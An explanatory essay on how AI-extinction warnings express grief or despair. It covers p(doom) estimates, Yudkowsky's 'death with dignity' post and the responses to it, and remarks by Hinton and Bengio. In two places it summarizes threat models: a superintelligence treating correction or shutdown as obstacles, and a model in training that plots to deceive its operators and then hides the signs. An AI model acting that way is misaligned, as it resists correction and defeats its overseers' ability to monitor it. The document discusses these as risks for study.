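# Grief, Despair and Mourning in Warnings That AI Will Cause Human Extinction

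## What counts as grief, despair or mourning in a warning about AI?

Since the early 2020s, a number of people who build advanced AI, study it or campaign against it have warned that it may cause human extinction. Most of them describe a risk, some describe a near-certainty, and a few talk about it the way people talk about a death in the family. The best-known example of this last group is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 post on "death with dignity." Critics often call all of these people "doomers," a word too broad to be much use because it covers both somebody who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and wants a new law and somebody who thinks it is already too late.

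They fear superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, gives one of the bleakest versions of the argument. It argues that an AI that can finish long, difficult projects must pursue its goals persistently and find ways around obstacles. Developers train such systems without designing their inner workings, and they have no reliable way to choose which goals a system ends up with. If a superintelligence had the wrong goals, attempts to correct it or switch it off would be obstacles to those goals, as would people who needed the same resources. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend, and MIRI's researchers think the field is nowhere near solving it for superintelligence.

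Not everyone who worries about AI accepts this account. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, says the danger lies in the power that superintelligence would confer and the dangerous technologies it would make more accessible, so keeping the machine from going "rogue" would not be enough. Other critics reject the premise. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, describe a subculture in the AI industry that fervently believes it is building "a machine god."

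People in these debates often state their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two people who quote the same figure may mean different things by it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the odds of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, but that category is wider than extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, has given more than 50% as his own impression and 10% over twenty years as the figure he would give a government. His lower estimates take into account the opinions of colleagues who worry less.

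A figure may also rest on a condition. MIRI's research leadership puts extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments make no aggressive response in the near term. That is not yet a p(doom). To get one, a person also needs the chance *r* that governments do respond, and the risk *a* that remains if they do. With *b* for the risk if they do not,

p(doom) = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

Two people who agree entirely about AI can still give different estimates of the risk of extinction because they disagree about what governments will do. Suppose *b* is 0.9 and, for illustration, that a firm response would cut the risk to 0.1. Someone who thinks such a response is as likely as not would put the overall risk at 0.5, while someone who gives it one chance in twenty would put it at 0.86.

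### Fear, grief, despair and mourning

Aristotle argued in *Rhetoric* that people feel fear only if they have "some faint expectation of escape." His evidence was that fear makes people think about what they can do, which nobody does when things are hopeless. He gave the example of men being flogged who are already half dead and no longer feel fear because they have grown callous about the future.

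Despair is the loss of hope of reaching an outcome one values, usually with less will to pursue it. In the terms of the formula, a person may despair because she thinks *a* is hardly lower than *b*, so that no response would help much. Or she may think that a response would work but that *r* is close to zero, because governments will never make one. A signed treaty would relieve only the second kind of despair. The definition does not depend on the size of p(doom). Someone who puts the risk at 10% can still despair if she believes that nothing anyone does could lower it to 9%.

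Anticipatory grief is grief for a loss that a person expects but has not yet suffered. A familiar example is a daughter who grieves for her terminally ill father while he is still alive. She thinks his death is likely, or at least real enough to imagine in detail, but she need not think that effort is pointless. She can consistently grieve for him and still drive him to the hospital, argue with the insurer and read about a drug trial. Her grief depends on how much she stands to lose and how likely the loss seems to her, while despair depends on whether she believes anything she does will matter.

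Grief takes time and strength, and some people who grieve for a dying person do withdraw before the end. This gives some support to the objection that grieving for someone means starting to treat him as gone, and so half conceding his death. But whether grief tends to cause withdrawal is a question for evidence, and withdrawal is not part of what grief is. People can also hope for more than one thing. A daughter who has given up on a cure can still try to get the patient one more summer, and a researcher who has given up on preventing superintelligence may still want it to come ten years later. A person can also despair without grieving, as may be true of a man who says that it is all over anyway and changes the subject.

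Mourning is the outward expression of grief, in words or ritual, and is often shared. It doesn't determine what mourners do next. Some take action after a funeral, such as suing the hospital, and others don't. But mourning is public and has conventions, and a funeral presupposes a death. A speaker who eulogizes the human race therefore suggests that extinction is likely, without giving a probability and perhaps without having one. Some people use the language of mourning more loosely. The philosopher Émile Torres took the title of *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026) from a political scientist's answer when Torres asked him, around 2017, how he was doing. Torres connects the remark with the state of the world in general, and it doesn't imply a probability of anything.

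### One claim in four registers

Hubinger's estimate makes a convenient specimen. Nobody spoke the sentences below; they are invented variations on a claim of roughly his kind.

| Register | Wording |
|---|---|
| Probability | "I put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at about 10%." |
| Alarm | "There is a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and the companies are still racing. Stop them." |
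| Lament | "There is a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. I look at my daughter's school photographs and I cry." |
| Declaration that nothing can be done | "AI is going to kill everyone within ten years, and nothing anyone does will change that." |

The bare probability gives only the claim, without the speaker's attitude, so hearers supply an attitude themselves. Axios points out that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. So the flattest of the four sentences may still alarm them.

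The alarm keeps the 10% and adds a factual claim that a listener can check, that the companies are racing. It also adds a claim of efficacy, the belief that some action would reduce the threat and that one is able to take it. "Stop them" makes sense only if stopping would help and somebody could bring it about. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, raises the same kind of alarm but puts the odds much higher. In Arc's account, he compares the situation to a car careening toward a cliff, where a passenger yells at the driver to stop rather than proposing a discussion of "gravity risk."

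From the lament, a listener learns that the speaker has taken the number to heart and has a particular child in mind. She learns nothing new about AI, and the estimate is still 10%, though she may well suspect that anyone who cries over it privately believes something worse. Real examples can be quite restrained. MIRI, describing its history of more than twenty years, writes that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency." This expresses regret about the past, but the same page also presents MIRI's current work as an effort to prevent extinction.

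Only the declaration changes the facts. It turns Hubinger's 10% into a near-certainty and adds that nothing would help, so anyone who used its words to report the estimate would misreport it. The two changes are independent. Someone could coherently, if oddly, believe that the risk is one in ten and that nobody can alter it. Someone could also believe that extinction is almost sure unless governments act. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a strong case that AI is dangerous does not by itself show that every remedy would fail.

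### Tragic and comic frames

Stephen O'Leary worked out a vocabulary for this kind of difference in *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), a study of how Americans have argued about the end of the world. As Berger recounts in *Ends and Means*, O'Leary wanted scholars to stop dismissing apocalyptic belief as irrational and to consider that the arguments persuade people. He took the idea of a "frame" from the critic Kenneth Burke. The end is final in a tragic frame, while in a comic frame no end need be final and regeneration is always possible. "Comic" here refers to the shape of a comedy, in which people blunder, find out and can put things right. A tragic telling of AI risk treats extinction as fated, and a comic one treats it as a human error that people can still correct.

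O'Leary's cases show that believers can change frames while still expecting the end. The preacher William Miller, who announced the Second Coming in the 1830s and 1840s, was most popular among veterans of the campaigns against slavery and drink. They had come to think that the evils they fought were so rooted in the nature of the cosmos that reform could not remove them. The American religious right moved in the other direction in the 1980s. As it gained power, it came to see reform as worth attempting, though it still expected an apocalyptic ending soon. Berger argues that the Millerites lost faith in reform for economic and political reasons that frames do little to explain, and that O'Leary overlooks the sheer desire for a cataclysm in Miller's writing. These are good objections to using the frames to explain why people come to expect the end, but weaker objections to using them to describe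 how a speaker tells the story.

In practice, the sign that a warning stops short of despair is the word "if." Religion News Service notes that religious apocalypticism and AI doomsaying both tend to include such a condition: at least some people will survive if they are faithful, or if they align AI with human values. MIRI's "upward of 90%" comes with one. Arc reports that Yudkowsky and Soares give odds of 99.5% and above 95%, yet they call for a worldwide ban on frontier AI research, which implies that they think extinction can still be prevented. These are near-certain doom claims in a comic frame. A speaker can also put 10% in a tragic frame by describing it as a roll of the dice that nobody can influence. An "if" offers very little hope, however, when the condition is as unlikely as every government on Earth agreeing by spring.

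Literary critics use "tragedy" in a different sense from O'Leary's. *Climate Tragedy* (2021) argues that tragic drama and fiction expose the conditions behind mass, undeserved suffering and move people to rebel together against them. If so, a story with a fated ending can leave its audience angry instead of resigned. O'Leary's distinction is about the ending a speaker foresees, not how the audience behaves afterward.

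### The mood of the times

Individual warnings also draw on assumptions that speaker and hearer already share. Torres uses the term "existential mood" for a public mood that arises from assumed answers to questions about human extinction: whether it is possible, how probable it is, whether the probability is rising, whether it could happen soon, whether it is inevitable in the long run, what could cause it, and whether some causes are still undiscovered. The first part of Torres's history *Human Extinction* (2024), titled "Existential Moods," traces how these answers changed from ancient Greece to the present.

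Bertrand Russell wrote in two of these moods. Physicists in the 1850s had worked out from the second law of thermodynamics that the Sun would burn out and the Earth freeze. In 1903 Russell lamented that all human achievement was "destined to extinction in the vast death of the solar system." The cause was natural, the date remote and the outcome unavoidable. Then in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands turned out two and a half times as powerful as expected and scattered radioactive particles around the globe. That December, as Torres relates in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), Russell told a radio audience of about eight million that "if many hydrogen bombs are used there will be universal death." Humans would cause this extinction, which might come tomorrow but depended on whether many hydrogen bombs were used. In O'Leary's sense, the 1903 lament is tragic and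 the broadcast, though far more urgent, is comic.

Torres thinks the present mood comes down to a belief that the worst is yet to come, and that the twenty-first century will be even more perilous than the twentieth, mainly because of climate change and AI. Salon cites a poll in which 55% of respondents were somewhat or very worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. A poll about worry is weak evidence of a mood, and much of the historical material comes from scientists, philosophers and novelists. Torres hedges too, describing a feeling that pervaded intellectual culture "if not society more generally." Still, the idea of a shared mood helps explain how people who have never encountered the arguments for AI risk can come to feel the dread. Bender and colleagues, who think the dread is baseless, report that friends, neighbors and relatives have been coming to them for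 reassurance.

A mood can also lose touch with the evidence. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Valentine (2025) repeats a friend's comparison of doom talk to a Shepard tone, an auditory illusion in which a looping pitch seems to rise forever. The comparison was about how people talk about the threat, and Valentine granted that AI itself had advanced. Valentine proposed that people reconsider the focus on doom if 2028 felt basically like mid-2025. That date has not come, but over the past year AI systems have become much more capable of working on their own, including on AI research. These advances make it harder to dismiss the latest alarm as only an illusion, though they do not show that any particular speaker's dread is in proportion.

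If a researcher weeps in public for the human race, does the weeping honestly reflect what the researcher believes, and how firmly? How does it affect the people who hear it?

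## What does the "death with dignity" post argue, and how did readers answer it?

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky told the readers of LessWrong that nobody was going to solve alignment. In the post's title, MIRI, his institute, announced a new "Death With Dignity" strategy, and more than 500 comments followed. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he started working on the problem in 2001 and "more or less founded the field" when nobody else thought it rewarding enough to work on. MIRI (2025) told prospective donors that from 2000 to about 2022 it had mainly done technical research, in the hope that people could one day build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe.

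### Why Yudkowsky thought survival was out of reach

Yudkowsky begins by concluding that humanity will not solve alignment, try very hard to, or even put up much of a fight. He says that MIRI has failed and knows it, and that the schemes of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, have no chance of working in real life.

He spends longest on Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks. He imagines that Olah's methods let somebody at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, notice that a system in training might be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what to do, but nobody knows, because detecting a possible plot doesn't show anyone how to build a system that won't plot. Management carries on, reasoning that the warning is uncertain, rival projects are close behind, and nothing would help anyway if the pessimists are right. Before long, the system stops showing signs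 of deception.

Yudkowsky's argument relies heavily on competition between AI companies. He says that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and stopped, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He concludes that getting people to listen is not the main problem. But in his example, companies stop voluntarily, one by one. The post does not examine a ban that would bind all of them at once.

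The post only sketches the reasons for its forecast. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky should lay out a complete model leading to doom before using such extreme rhetoric. A MIRI employee pointed other puzzled readers to the long transcripts of discussions with fellow researchers that MIRI had been publishing since November 2021. Readers who had not followed those discussions saw little of the argument for the forecast.

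### A goal that can still move

Yudkowsky says people will find it hard to keep trying if the chance of survival is so low that doubling it takes it "from 0% to 0%." He suggests that they stop aiming at survival, at least emotionally, and aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

A sympathetic summary, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, explains Yudkowsky's reasoning well. Somebody who badly wants humanity to survive but thinks nothing she can do gives it a decent chance may do nothing at all. She could try to change her psychology so that long odds no longer paralyze her, but few people manage that. She could persuade herself that the odds are better than they are. Or she could keep her belief about the odds and change her goal. Yudkowsky recommends changing the goal because somebody who talks herself into thinking survival is likely will go on to make poor predictions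 about AI, and then poor decisions.

He gives bleak examples of dignity. He writes that it would look better on humanity's tombstone if the managers of the fatal project had received a heroic warning and found reasonable-sounding grounds to ignore it than if nobody had warned them. He is sad that Earth is failing but not sorry that MIRI tried, because he thinks it would have been worse to die wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough.

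He then half admits that survival is still part of the plan. His picture of AI may be wrong in a way that makes the problem easier than he thinks. Humanity could use such a "miracle" only if people had already done the groundwork, which is the same work that earns dignity. He warns readers not to count on this, and compares it to rocketry, where engineers' misunderstandings usually make the rocket explode sooner than they expected.

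### Dignity points and log odds

Yudkowsky gives dignity a unit, half in jest, by measuring it in humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival, then

log odds = log₂ [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

Log odds in base 2 are measured in bits, so a project that doubles the odds of survival adds one bit, or one dignity point. When the chance of survival is tiny, doubling the odds very nearly doubles the chance. His "0%" must be rounded, because at exactly zero the log odds are minus infinity and no project could improve them.

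| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after one bit | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | about 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | about 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 198 to 1 | about 99.5% | 0.5 |

Each row is worth one dignity point. Someone who cares only about the chance that people survive would value the middle row about 167 times as much as the top one.

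For many everyday choices, log odds and plain probability give the same ranking. They always do when two projects start from the same chance of survival and their effects are known, because one measure rises whenever the other does. For example, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.3% beats raising it to 0.2% on either measure.

Ranking projects by log odds can give a different order from ranking them by chance of survival when people are unsure how bad things are. Suppose a researcher thinks it 90% likely that humanity's chance is 0.1% and 10% likely that it is 50%. One project would add two bits if the chance is 0.1% and nothing otherwise. Another would add half a bit if the chance is 50% and nothing otherwise. On average the first adds 1.8 bits and the second 0.05, so the first ranks far higher by log odds. But the first raises the expected chance of survival by only about 0.27 percentage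 points, against 0.86 for the second. A commenter on the post made the general point that ordinary expected value gives people a reason to work on the possibility that they are too pessimistic, and that the logarithmic measure removes that reason.

Yudkowsky uses plain probability, rather than the logarithm, to explain his own effort. He says that he fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, because effort makes the most difference there.

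Measuring dignity in log odds also causes trouble with gambles. Another commenter compared a project that leaves humanity with a flat 0.5% chance of survival and one that leaves it with either 0.1% or 1%, depending on a coin toss. The coin toss gives a better overall chance, 0.55%, but its average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the flat 0.5%, so anyone maximizing average dignity would refuse it. Such a person might even avoid finding out how the coin had landed, because learning the result would lower dignity by about 0.8 bits on average without changing anybody's prospects. When survival is nearly certain, the bias reverses, and average log odds can favor a gamble that lowers the overall chance of survival.

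The best defense of log odds in the thread was an analogy to gambling. A bettor who expects many more bets should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling her money, because she has a 49% chance of being left with nothing to bet. She does better by betting a fraction each time. Similarly, people near the bottom of the curve can use log odds as a short-run guide, while their long-run aim remains survival itself, if they expect many further chances to improve the odds and no chance of one huge gain. The objector was only partly satisfied, arguing that people who expect a long run of improvements should already think survival more likely than they say.

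The defense works under its stated conditions, and it makes dignity points a rule of thumb. It also helps explain why gaining a single bit might be worthwhile when humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%. Ten such bits would raise that chance to just over 50%. The tenth alone would add nearly 17 percentage points, but only if the other nine were in place. Yudkowsky raises this possibility but tells readers not to get their hopes up. He expects a few useful projects and much more bad news.

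Even some of Yudkowsky's opponents liked a more modest use of log odds, which is to measure progress in a way that people with different estimates of the risk can agree on. A commenter who disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims imagined a breakthrough that cut one person's estimate from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. In percentages, the first estimate halves and the second hardly changes, but in bits they fall by similar amounts, about 1.2 and 1.0. Another reader compared people with such different estimates to survivors of a plane crash who disagree about how far away the shore is but can still agree on how far they have swum.

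### Giving up, wishful schemes and wailing

The rest of the post answers questions from imagined readers. The first is whether dying with dignity means accepting death and no longer fighting a hopeless battle. Yudkowsky calls this ridiculous, since giving up would not improve the log odds of survival. He also won't pretend not to regret the death of his planet. But in the same answer he says that he burned himself out to some degree in the hopeful years and is now taking some time off and trying "a little less hard." He presents this as kindness to himself when the world is ending anyway. So the post does allow some easing off, at least for someone who is already worn out.

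The next reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and asks why not act as though it will work, since everyone is dead anyway if it can't. Yudkowsky answers that people rarely stop at one such assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they say again that they may as well assume it away, and they lose count. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 0.03%. He allows that expected utility might justify one such bet, ever. He also thinks desperate schemes usually do harm, because the people who invent them dismiss objections by saying that we are all doomed otherwise.

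Yudkowsky advises readers not to run through the streets wailing of doom, but to have a breakdown in their bedroom or with a trusted friend. Public hysterics, he says, would lead others to associate belief in doom with people who cannot control their emotions, and that would hurt if an unexpected hope appeared. He wants people to state the belief openly and keep the worst of the feeling private, which is odd advice to find in the most famous document of AI despair. He is no softer in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), where he says that when journalists ask how he is coping with the end of the world, he usually credits a great distaste for drama and remembering that "it's not about me." He adds that going insane over it would be a boring trope and beneath his dignity.

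### Comforting lies and panic

Yudkowsky rejects pretending that everything is fine, just as he rejects wailing, mainly because lying damages trust. If good people lie whenever they think the cause deserves it, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate even with one another. If some hope appeared, the people who had been soothing the public would have to undo their deceptions before anyone would act with them.

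His other reason applies only when things look hopeless. He says breaking one's ethics might be worth debating if it would save the world, but it won't, so there is no reason to do it. He compares the temptation to robbing a bank to give to the poor, a plan that looks good only to people who overlook most of its consequences. One commenter disagreed, writing that nothing mattered more than preserving humanity, so people should break moral rules for even a tiny improvement in the odds. Someone replied that most people's judgments about tiny improvements are wrong, often even about whether the act helps or harms. That answer is better than the appeal to hopelessness because it also applies to people who think survival is quite likely.

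Yudkowsky also addresses whether it is unwise to speak so plainly when fools may be driven to desperation. He replies that he tried for a while to follow the rule of not panicking people, that it didn't particularly work, and that no plans are left for a panic to disrupt. He grants that some people who overhear such talk may do unhelpful things, but he accepts that risk because he believes that if people survive, it will be partly because they talked about the problem.

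This is the weakest part of the argument for candor. Silence failed, but that doesn't show that speaking would do better. The claim that no plans remain to disrupt depends on his own near-certainty, so it doesn't help a speaker who puts the risk at 10% or even 50% and thinks some plans are worth protecting. He also treats panic mainly as a danger to the effort and hardly considers its effect on the person who panics, though one reader said that the post had brought them to tears. The argument from trust still holds. It rules out lying about the risk, but leaves open when, to whom and in what words to speak.

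### How much of it was a joke?

The last imagined reader has noticed the date and asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky had introduced this exchange as an easy line of retreat for people who might panic. He answers, "Why, of course!", then qualifies this by calling the post a preview of what he might need to say later if matters get that desperate. When the relieved reader asks which mental world to live in, he says to work out what is true and let no other consideration enter.

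Many readers could not tell what to make of the post. A MIRI employee eventually posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had reviewed and endorsed. According to the clarification, only the title and the last answer were jokes, the title because a high p(doom) is not a strategy, and the last answer because Yudkowsky pretended in it that the rest was a joke. Everything else, including the "0%", was his honest view in his usual colloquial style.

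The employee also corrected some guesses about MIRI. A plurality of its research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, did think humanity's chances were very low. But MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. Not all of them shared Yudkowsky's gloom, either. In a survey about a year earlier, the five who replied had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of them gave humanity about a one-in-three chance.

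Other evidence supports reading the post as serious. Yudkowsky had written of "trying to die with more dignity" in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, and he kept using the phrase after the April 2022 post. But the confusion lasted. In Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a nonreligious winter gathering, the speaker quotes the post and admits not knowing how seriously to take it.

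The joke is also inconsistent with the rest of the post. A few paragraphs after refusing to comfort people with lies, Yudkowsky offers the frightened reader a comforting falsehood. The irony is so obvious that it probably fooled few readers for long, and he does tell the reader to find out what is true. But he is hardly speaking plainly when he means some readers to see through the denial and invites others to believe it.

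### AI_WAIFU's refusal

A commenter with the username AI_WAIFU swore and rejected the idea. The commenter wrote that, whatever the odds and whatever the best course of action, making dignity the goal was on an emotional level "tantamount to giving up," and that they would not fight nearly as hard for it. If humanity did make it, they did not want to look back and see that they had settled for that goal.

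AI_WAIFU's complaint is about psychology; AI_WAIFU did not dispute Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk. Yudkowsky explicitly tells people to keep fighting, but that only partly answers the complaint, because AI_WAIFU predicts that people who adopt Yudkowsky's goal will stop fighting.

The comments offer some support to each side. One reader said that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment themselves, and planned to start with four days of thinking about it. Another had decided that they could not leave the problem to the experts. Others found the post depressing and could not see why anyone had upvoted it. Somebody remarked that people can see almost no chance and still "go out swinging," and got the reply that most people cannot. People who comment on such a post are not a representative sample, and anyone who drifted away from the field because of it had little reason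 to come back and say so.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, put the objection more patiently. He took his alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a card or a slip by the opponent that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind gains little by cutting her losses. She should work out which unlikely events would save her and play so that she wins if one of them happens. She knows she will probably lose but keeps trying to win until the game is over.

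Ladish said his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's except in connotation. He wanted to say "playing" instead of "dying," and he wanted to keep hope, which he found useful and thought compatible with an honest view of the odds. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after repeatedly hearing from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail.

The replies to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* exposed a weakness in the card-game analogy. A card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows everything that might save humanity from AI, so somebody who plays hard for the one out she has thought of may wreck others she never noticed. One commenter recommended imagining a voice that screams "you do not know all your outs" until it sinks in. Another pointed out that any sacrifice is worth it in a game, because the narrowest win beats any loss, while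 in life a painful measure may be justified if it improves the odds by 2% but not if it improves them by 0.02%. A third pictured a hundred people each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way.

Ladish had anticipated some of this. He told readers not to bet on something unlikely because it was comforting and, if they saw no way to succeed, to spend their time looking for one. He made a useful distinction between assuming that a pet scheme will work and working on something any plausible plan would need, even if the plan's other parts may never come together. He also thought the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than people coming up with dangerous ones. A critic agreed that most readers would respond well to the post but worried about the exceptions, since a plan that does great damage is much easier to devise than one that solves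 the problem.

One defender of Yudkowsky's wording said that its whole value lay in its sensitivity to differences between plans. A pessimist asked which of two plans is likelier to save the world will say that neither has a chance, and learn nothing, but she may see at once which is more dignified. The defender compared useful work to tidying a codebase when you don't know where the bugs are, which improves the prospects even if you have no particular way to save the world in mind. Asking about dignity only works if people's sense of it tracks what helps, and the defender noted that it would fail for anyone who takes dignity to mean not making a fuss.

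### Different phrases for different minds

Since the strategies are supposed to be the same, much of the quarrel is about which words help which people. The MIRI side largely conceded this. One reply to AI_WAIFU recommended trying different attitudes and keeping whichever works, and cited both Soares's advice to "Detach the Grim-o-Meter" and the opposite advice to feel emotions that match reality. On this view, "dignity" protects people who are tempted to fool themselves, and defiance protects people who are likely to lose heart. Ladish was very confident that "dignity" was counterproductive for him, but not very confident that "outs" would be better in general.

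A person may also need different words at different times. One commenter had gone through something like mourning and acceptance in October 2017 and thought that was important, but did not want to be in that mood hour to hour while working.

This advice is sensible for someone choosing their own motto, but less useful to someone addressing a large audience, who can't choose a different phrase for each listener. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, once objected to MIRI's use of the word "dignity". A MIRI employee apologized and suggested that, if the word stayed in use, someone should explain how to make a web browser replace it with something sillier.

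### What the phrase brings with it

When Ladish searched the web for "dying with dignity," the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their own lives. The phrase made him think of someone peaceful who isn't fighting to survive. *Death with Awesomeness*, a parody written two years after the post, also associates dignity with a slow, quiet death in a hospital bed, surrounded by family.

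One commenter argued that Yudkowsky used "dignity" in its ordinary sense of being worthy of respect, since he claims that a civilization facing extinction earns respect by trying to survive. Others suggested that he had a soldier's death in mind. These are fair readings, but they depend on having read the post. Many people associate "death with dignity" with declining treatment, and Yudkowsky defined it to mean something close to the opposite. For a patient, a dignified death may involve a do-not-resuscitate order, which lowers the odds of survival and so would score negative points on his scale.

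The wording is only partly to blame, however. "Acceptance" can mean believing that death is coming, no longer hoping to avoid it, or no longer resisting it, and Yudkowsky rejects only the last of these. He asserts that survival is unattainable and tells readers not to set their hearts on it. So people who hear resignation in the phrase are wrong only about the effort. In effect, he asks for despair without the loss of will that usually comes with it. One commenter proposed "Die fighting with dignity" as a marginal improvement, which would at least have put the effort into the slogan.

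### From technical research to public alarm

After the post, MIRI shifted its focus toward stopping frontier AI development. In March 2023 *Time* published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, in which he argued that a proposed six-month pause was far too short and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take thirty years or more. In a strategy update in early 2024, MIRI (2024) said that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on. MIRI explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI for a very long time. That May, MIRI (2024) said in its communications strategy that its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide.

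Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book in 2025, and by the end of that year MIRI had about seven people working on communications, had published a draft treaty and was trying to raise $6 million. Its fundraising appeal described the default outcome as lethal but the situation as "not hopeless." This growing campaign counts against reading the post as surrender.

It is weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky believed in April 2022, because MIRI later changed its mind on an important point. In the post, he denied that the problem was mainly one of getting people to listen. Two years later, MIRI's plan was to get governments to listen. MIRI may have been following the post's own advice to stay clear-eyed until an unexpected opening appeared and then use it. The change may also show that "unattainable" was too strong, since Yudkowsky had written off survival without examining the remedy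 that MIRI now thinks most viable.

Yudkowsky's case for candor carried over almost unchanged into MIRI's 2024 update, where MIRI called candid and honest communication a good default and a way to bring its arguments into mainstream debate. But bluntness about other people's work can put off the allies a public campaign needs. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) complained that Yudkowsky had spent years being maximally pessimistic about every technical approach, for reasons the commenter could not work out. The commenter thought this was hurting MIRI's cause, because a treaty to stop AI is much more likely if society's technical experts are on MIRI's side.

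## Which prominent researchers have voiced grief or despair in public, and what did they say?

Very few well-known AI researchers have said publicly that extinction is unavoidable. More have said they regret part of their life's work, or that the danger is serious and close. Podcast hosts, headline writers and readers have often interpreted both kinds of statement as despair, so it is important to quote them exactly.

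### Yudkowsky on Bankless

In February 2023, ten months after the "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky presented his forecast on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast whose audience mostly didn't read LessWrong. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, wanted to talk about ChatGPT, and they titled the episode "We're All Gonna Die."

Yudkowsky began lightly, saying he was within one standard deviation of his "own peculiar little mean." He said ChatGPT itself posed zero danger because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong. He hoped the technology would stall and ten slow years would follow, but he predicted that some of the money pouring into AI would end up buying a real advance, and said that "we are hearing the last winds start to blow." When Adams asked how people would experience a superintelligence, Yudkowsky answered that they mostly wouldn't get to observe it, "because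 you are dead, unfortunately."

The hosts opened the episode with a clip of the line about the winds, leaving out the hope for a lull that came just before it. This hardly distorts his view, since he had said he was not predicting a lull. But it gave the episode a mournful opening, when the conversation itself had started with jokes.

Adams then told listeners to stop there if they weren't ready for an existential crisis. He recorded this introduction soon after the interview, which he said had left him shaken. He wanted to refute Yudkowsky but didn't know enough to. He said he appreciated his honesty, almost as a patient might appreciate a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness. Hoffman explained that they had abandoned their agenda partway through because "what was the point?" He tended to shrug such things off, and he was surprised at how hard it had hit Adams, who said, half joking,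 that he would need some counseling.

Adams summed up the message as a claim that AI will destroy humanity and that "there's really not much we can do to stop it." He accepted this forecast of near-certain doom without being able to check the argument. His comparison with the doctor omits that a patient has reason to believe a terminal diagnosis because doctors have seen many people with the same disease, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence arrive. The episode is a rare record of two people hearing the same forecast in the same conversation, with one badly upset and the other mostly not, but it doesn't cover how either felt a month later.

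### Hinton's regret

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. The *Times* also reported, paraphrasing him, that a part of him now regretted his life's work. It quoted him directly as consoling himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have.

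Hinton's regret is about the past and doesn't imply that the future is hopeless. His excuse, that somebody else would have built the same thing, is gloomier. If it's true, he did little harm by building it, but he could also have done little good by refusing.

He was more precise in October 2024, on the day he won the Nobel Prize. He distinguished the guilt of someone who did what he knew he shouldn't from the regret of someone who would do the same again in the same circumstances, though it may turn out badly. He said he had only the second. He worried that systems more intelligent than people would eventually take control, a fear that leaves open whether anyone can prevent it.

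### Bengio and the word "lost"

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, gave an interview that the BBC published on 31 May 2023 under the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work." He said it was "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside." He added, "You could say I feel lost," and went on to say that you have to keep going, engage, discuss and encourage others to think with you.

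That August, Bengio published a correction, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, on his own website. He wrote that he had never made the statement in the headline, "not to the BBC nor to any other media." He also gave a longer version of his sentence about emotional challenge, saying it was hard especially for someone who, like him, had built a career and an identity around bringing something useful to humanity and to science. He didn't mention the words "You could say I feel lost."

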